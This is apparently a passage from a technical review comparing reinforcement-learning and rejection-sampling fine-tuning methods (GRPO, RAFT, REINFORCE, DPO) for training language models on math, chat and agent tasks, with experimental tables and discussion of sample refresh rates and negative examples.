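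Removing prompts with only incorrect answers from the Llama runs produced the largest gain of any single change. Removing prompts with only correct answers helped little by itself. Removing both kinds gave a method called Reinforce-Rej, which scored 28.5% on Llama and 56.4% on Qwen, about the same as GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

One of the paper's tests doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives zero weight to every answer when all are wrong, so it should have brought much of the same benefit, but it increased the drift from the starting model and did not improve the reward. Filtering clearly helped REINFORCE in this set-up, but subtracting the mean must also affect training in some other way.

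The harm also depends on scoring wrong answers as −1. If they score 0, REINFORCE without a baseline already ignores them.

### One batch of answers on a counting task

Chaudhry asked whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning can match GRPO when both use the same prompts and the same verifier. The task was synthetic. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, which is 652.

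The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA. Chaudhry used three sets of training prompts:

- 100 easy problems, which the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts;
- 100 problems of mixed difficulty;
- a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the model solved at least once but not every time.

For fine-tuning, the starting model wrote 192 answers to each prompt, and the training set included every correct answer, with exact duplicates removed. GRPO drew eight answers per prompt from the current policy at each of 300 steps. Each combination of method and prompt set ran with three random seeds. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training began. He tuned the settings for fine-tuning but not for GRPO.

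The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always picks the most probable token. The starting model scored 67.3%.

| Method | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| GRPO's lead | 8.4 points | 9.2 points | 10.9 points |

Only the comparison on curated prompts was registered in advance. GRPO's lead there has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.1 points, but GRPO also sampled more answers, 19,200 against 14,016. Extra sampling doesn't explain the lead, because the lead was similar in the other two comparisons, where both methods sampled 19,200 answers. Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results.

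Fine-tuning barely improved on the starting model by this measure. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated prompts came from hard problems. The starting model scored 29% on these problems, GRPO trained on mixed prompts reached 58%, and none of the fine-tuned versions exceeded 30%.

Fine-tuning looked better when the model sampled its answers at random, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, compared with 70% to 77% for GRPO. But a GRPO run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60%. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model mostly to finish its answers properly.

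GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not enable it to solve new ones. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

To measure the value of fresh samples, Chaudhry ran three rounds of fine-tuning on the curated prompts, with each round after the first using answers from the model trained in the previous round. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. This estimate is rough because the repeated version also trained on more answers, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

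Answers that ran past the length limit counted as wrong, which hurt GRPO more because its answers were longer. On the main test, GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points even if every cut-off answer from fine-tuning counted as correct and every one from GRPO as wrong. On a set of harder problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers, too many for a firm conclusion.

The experiment covers one synthetic task and one small model. On a separate test of school mathematics, the trained models were much closer, with GRPO scoring about 93% and fine-tuning 91% to 92%, up from 88%. The version of fine-tuning that clearly lost was also a weak one, because it sampled answers once and reused them for several passes.

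### How often must the samples be refreshed?

Different sampling schedules are the most obvious reason Xiong and colleagues found near parity and Chaudhry did not. RAFT drew new answers after every small set of updates, while Chaudhry's repeated fine-tuning made about 650 updates per round.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only this schedule for DPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a verifier and, separately, on real chat prompts with a learned reward model. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks in the table.

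| Method | New answers | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| DPO | before training only | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO | every 100 updates | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO | every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO | every update | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Fresh answers mattered a great deal, and more on chat than on mathematics. On mathematics, though, sampling new answers every 100 updates worked as well as sampling them at every update. A developer may therefore lose little by sampling in moderately large batches, and can generate each batch while training continues.

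Every version of DPO here also learned from bad answers, so these results isolate the effect of refreshing. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so the results don't show that RAFT would improve as much. The chat reward model favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during training. To limit this, the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-corrected reward.

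### How much do bad answers help?

Carrino and colleagues found that GRPO without negative advantages fails on a very small model. They also tested RAFT and simpler versions of GRPO. One of these, RGRA, keeps GRPO's advantage estimate but removes the probability ratio and clipping. The table gives average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
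|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 8.7% | 19.0% | 36.0% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 22.6% | 19.0% | 30.9% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 20.1% | 37.3% |
| RGRA | 26.5% | 20.2% | 38.3% |

Clipping was unnecessary here, as Ahmadian and colleagues had found on preference tasks. The baseline mattered more, because without it the largest model ended up below its starting score of 32.8%.

RAFT ruined the smallest model, which had started at 19.8%, shrinking its answers to almost nothing within 20 steps. The reward may have contributed. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and RAFT trains on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt even if all are wrong. When all eight attempts failed, that answer could be a short wrong one in the right format. Keeping only correct answers, as Xiong and colleagues did in their experiment, would have excluded it.

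Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, but the results for the two larger models don't support so strong a claim, since RAFT trailed GRPO by only 1.1 and 1.3 points. The true gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is probably larger, because RAFT did better on one test with just 40 questions. Without that test, GRPO led by 2.9 points, and on two Chinese mathematics benchmarks it led by 4.9. In a separate number puzzle, models trained with RAFT tended to give an answer directly, while those trained with GRPO or RGRA wrote out and revised their reasoning.

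Training on wrong answers may matter most for keeping a model's answers varied. Chaudhry reports that Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcing only correct answers improves accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance of success over many attempts, while penalising only wrong answers often matches full GRPO. Penalising wrong answers doesn't fully preserve variety, however, since Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply on mathematics with both GRPO and frequently refreshed DPO, which also learn from wrong answers.

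A method that can use every sample may still benefit from rejecting some, because some bad answers are more useful than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers. It uses a reversed form of GRPO to train a model to write plausible but incorrect solutions, then uses these as negative examples. A run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which trains a web-search agent with RLOO, discards runs that were too long or that failed because of server errors or connection timeouts. This keeps the agent from learning to avoid reasonable actions.

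### Do easy prompts crowd out hard ones?

The training sets in Chaudhry's experiment contained mostly answers to easy problems, because easy prompts yield many more correct answers. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 training examples, or 7%. GRPO drew the same number of answers per prompt and learned from both correct and incorrect ones.

Easier problems also dropped out of GRPO's gradient as the model mastered them. Early in the runs on mixed prompts, 26% to 29% of groups had eight identical rewards and so contributed nothing to the gradient. By the end, the share was 61% to 70%.

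Chaudhry expected that removing uninformative prompts beforehand would let fine-tuning recover most of GRPO's advantage. But fine-tuning on the curated prompts scored 2.7 points lower than fine-tuning on the full mixed set. Curation did not remove the imbalance between easy and hard prompts, since a prompt solved in seven of eight attempts still supplied about seven times as many examples as one solved in one of eight. Chaudhry did not try keeping the same number of correct answers for each prompt, which would have been a better test.

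Weighting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, RAFT also kept more answers from easy prompts, yet RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO. They drew prompts from a far larger pool, with at most four answers each, so the model had less chance to overfit to a few easy problems.

### Agents

Developers of agents, which take many actions before they receive a reward, now mostly choose policy-gradient methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents to work in AppWorld, a simulated environment where they write code to operate everyday apps. It uses a version of PPO that replaces the value model with a leave-one-out baseline like RLOO's. *Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant approach to building such specialised agents. Its method raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's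 task completion score on AppWorld by more than 50 points, using only the final outcome as the reward.

*Training Long-context, Multi-turn Software Engineering Agents With Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 20% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software repositories, after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and then 39% after reinforcement learning. But this only compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, and further rounds of fine-tuning on fresh successful runs might have closed part of the gap.
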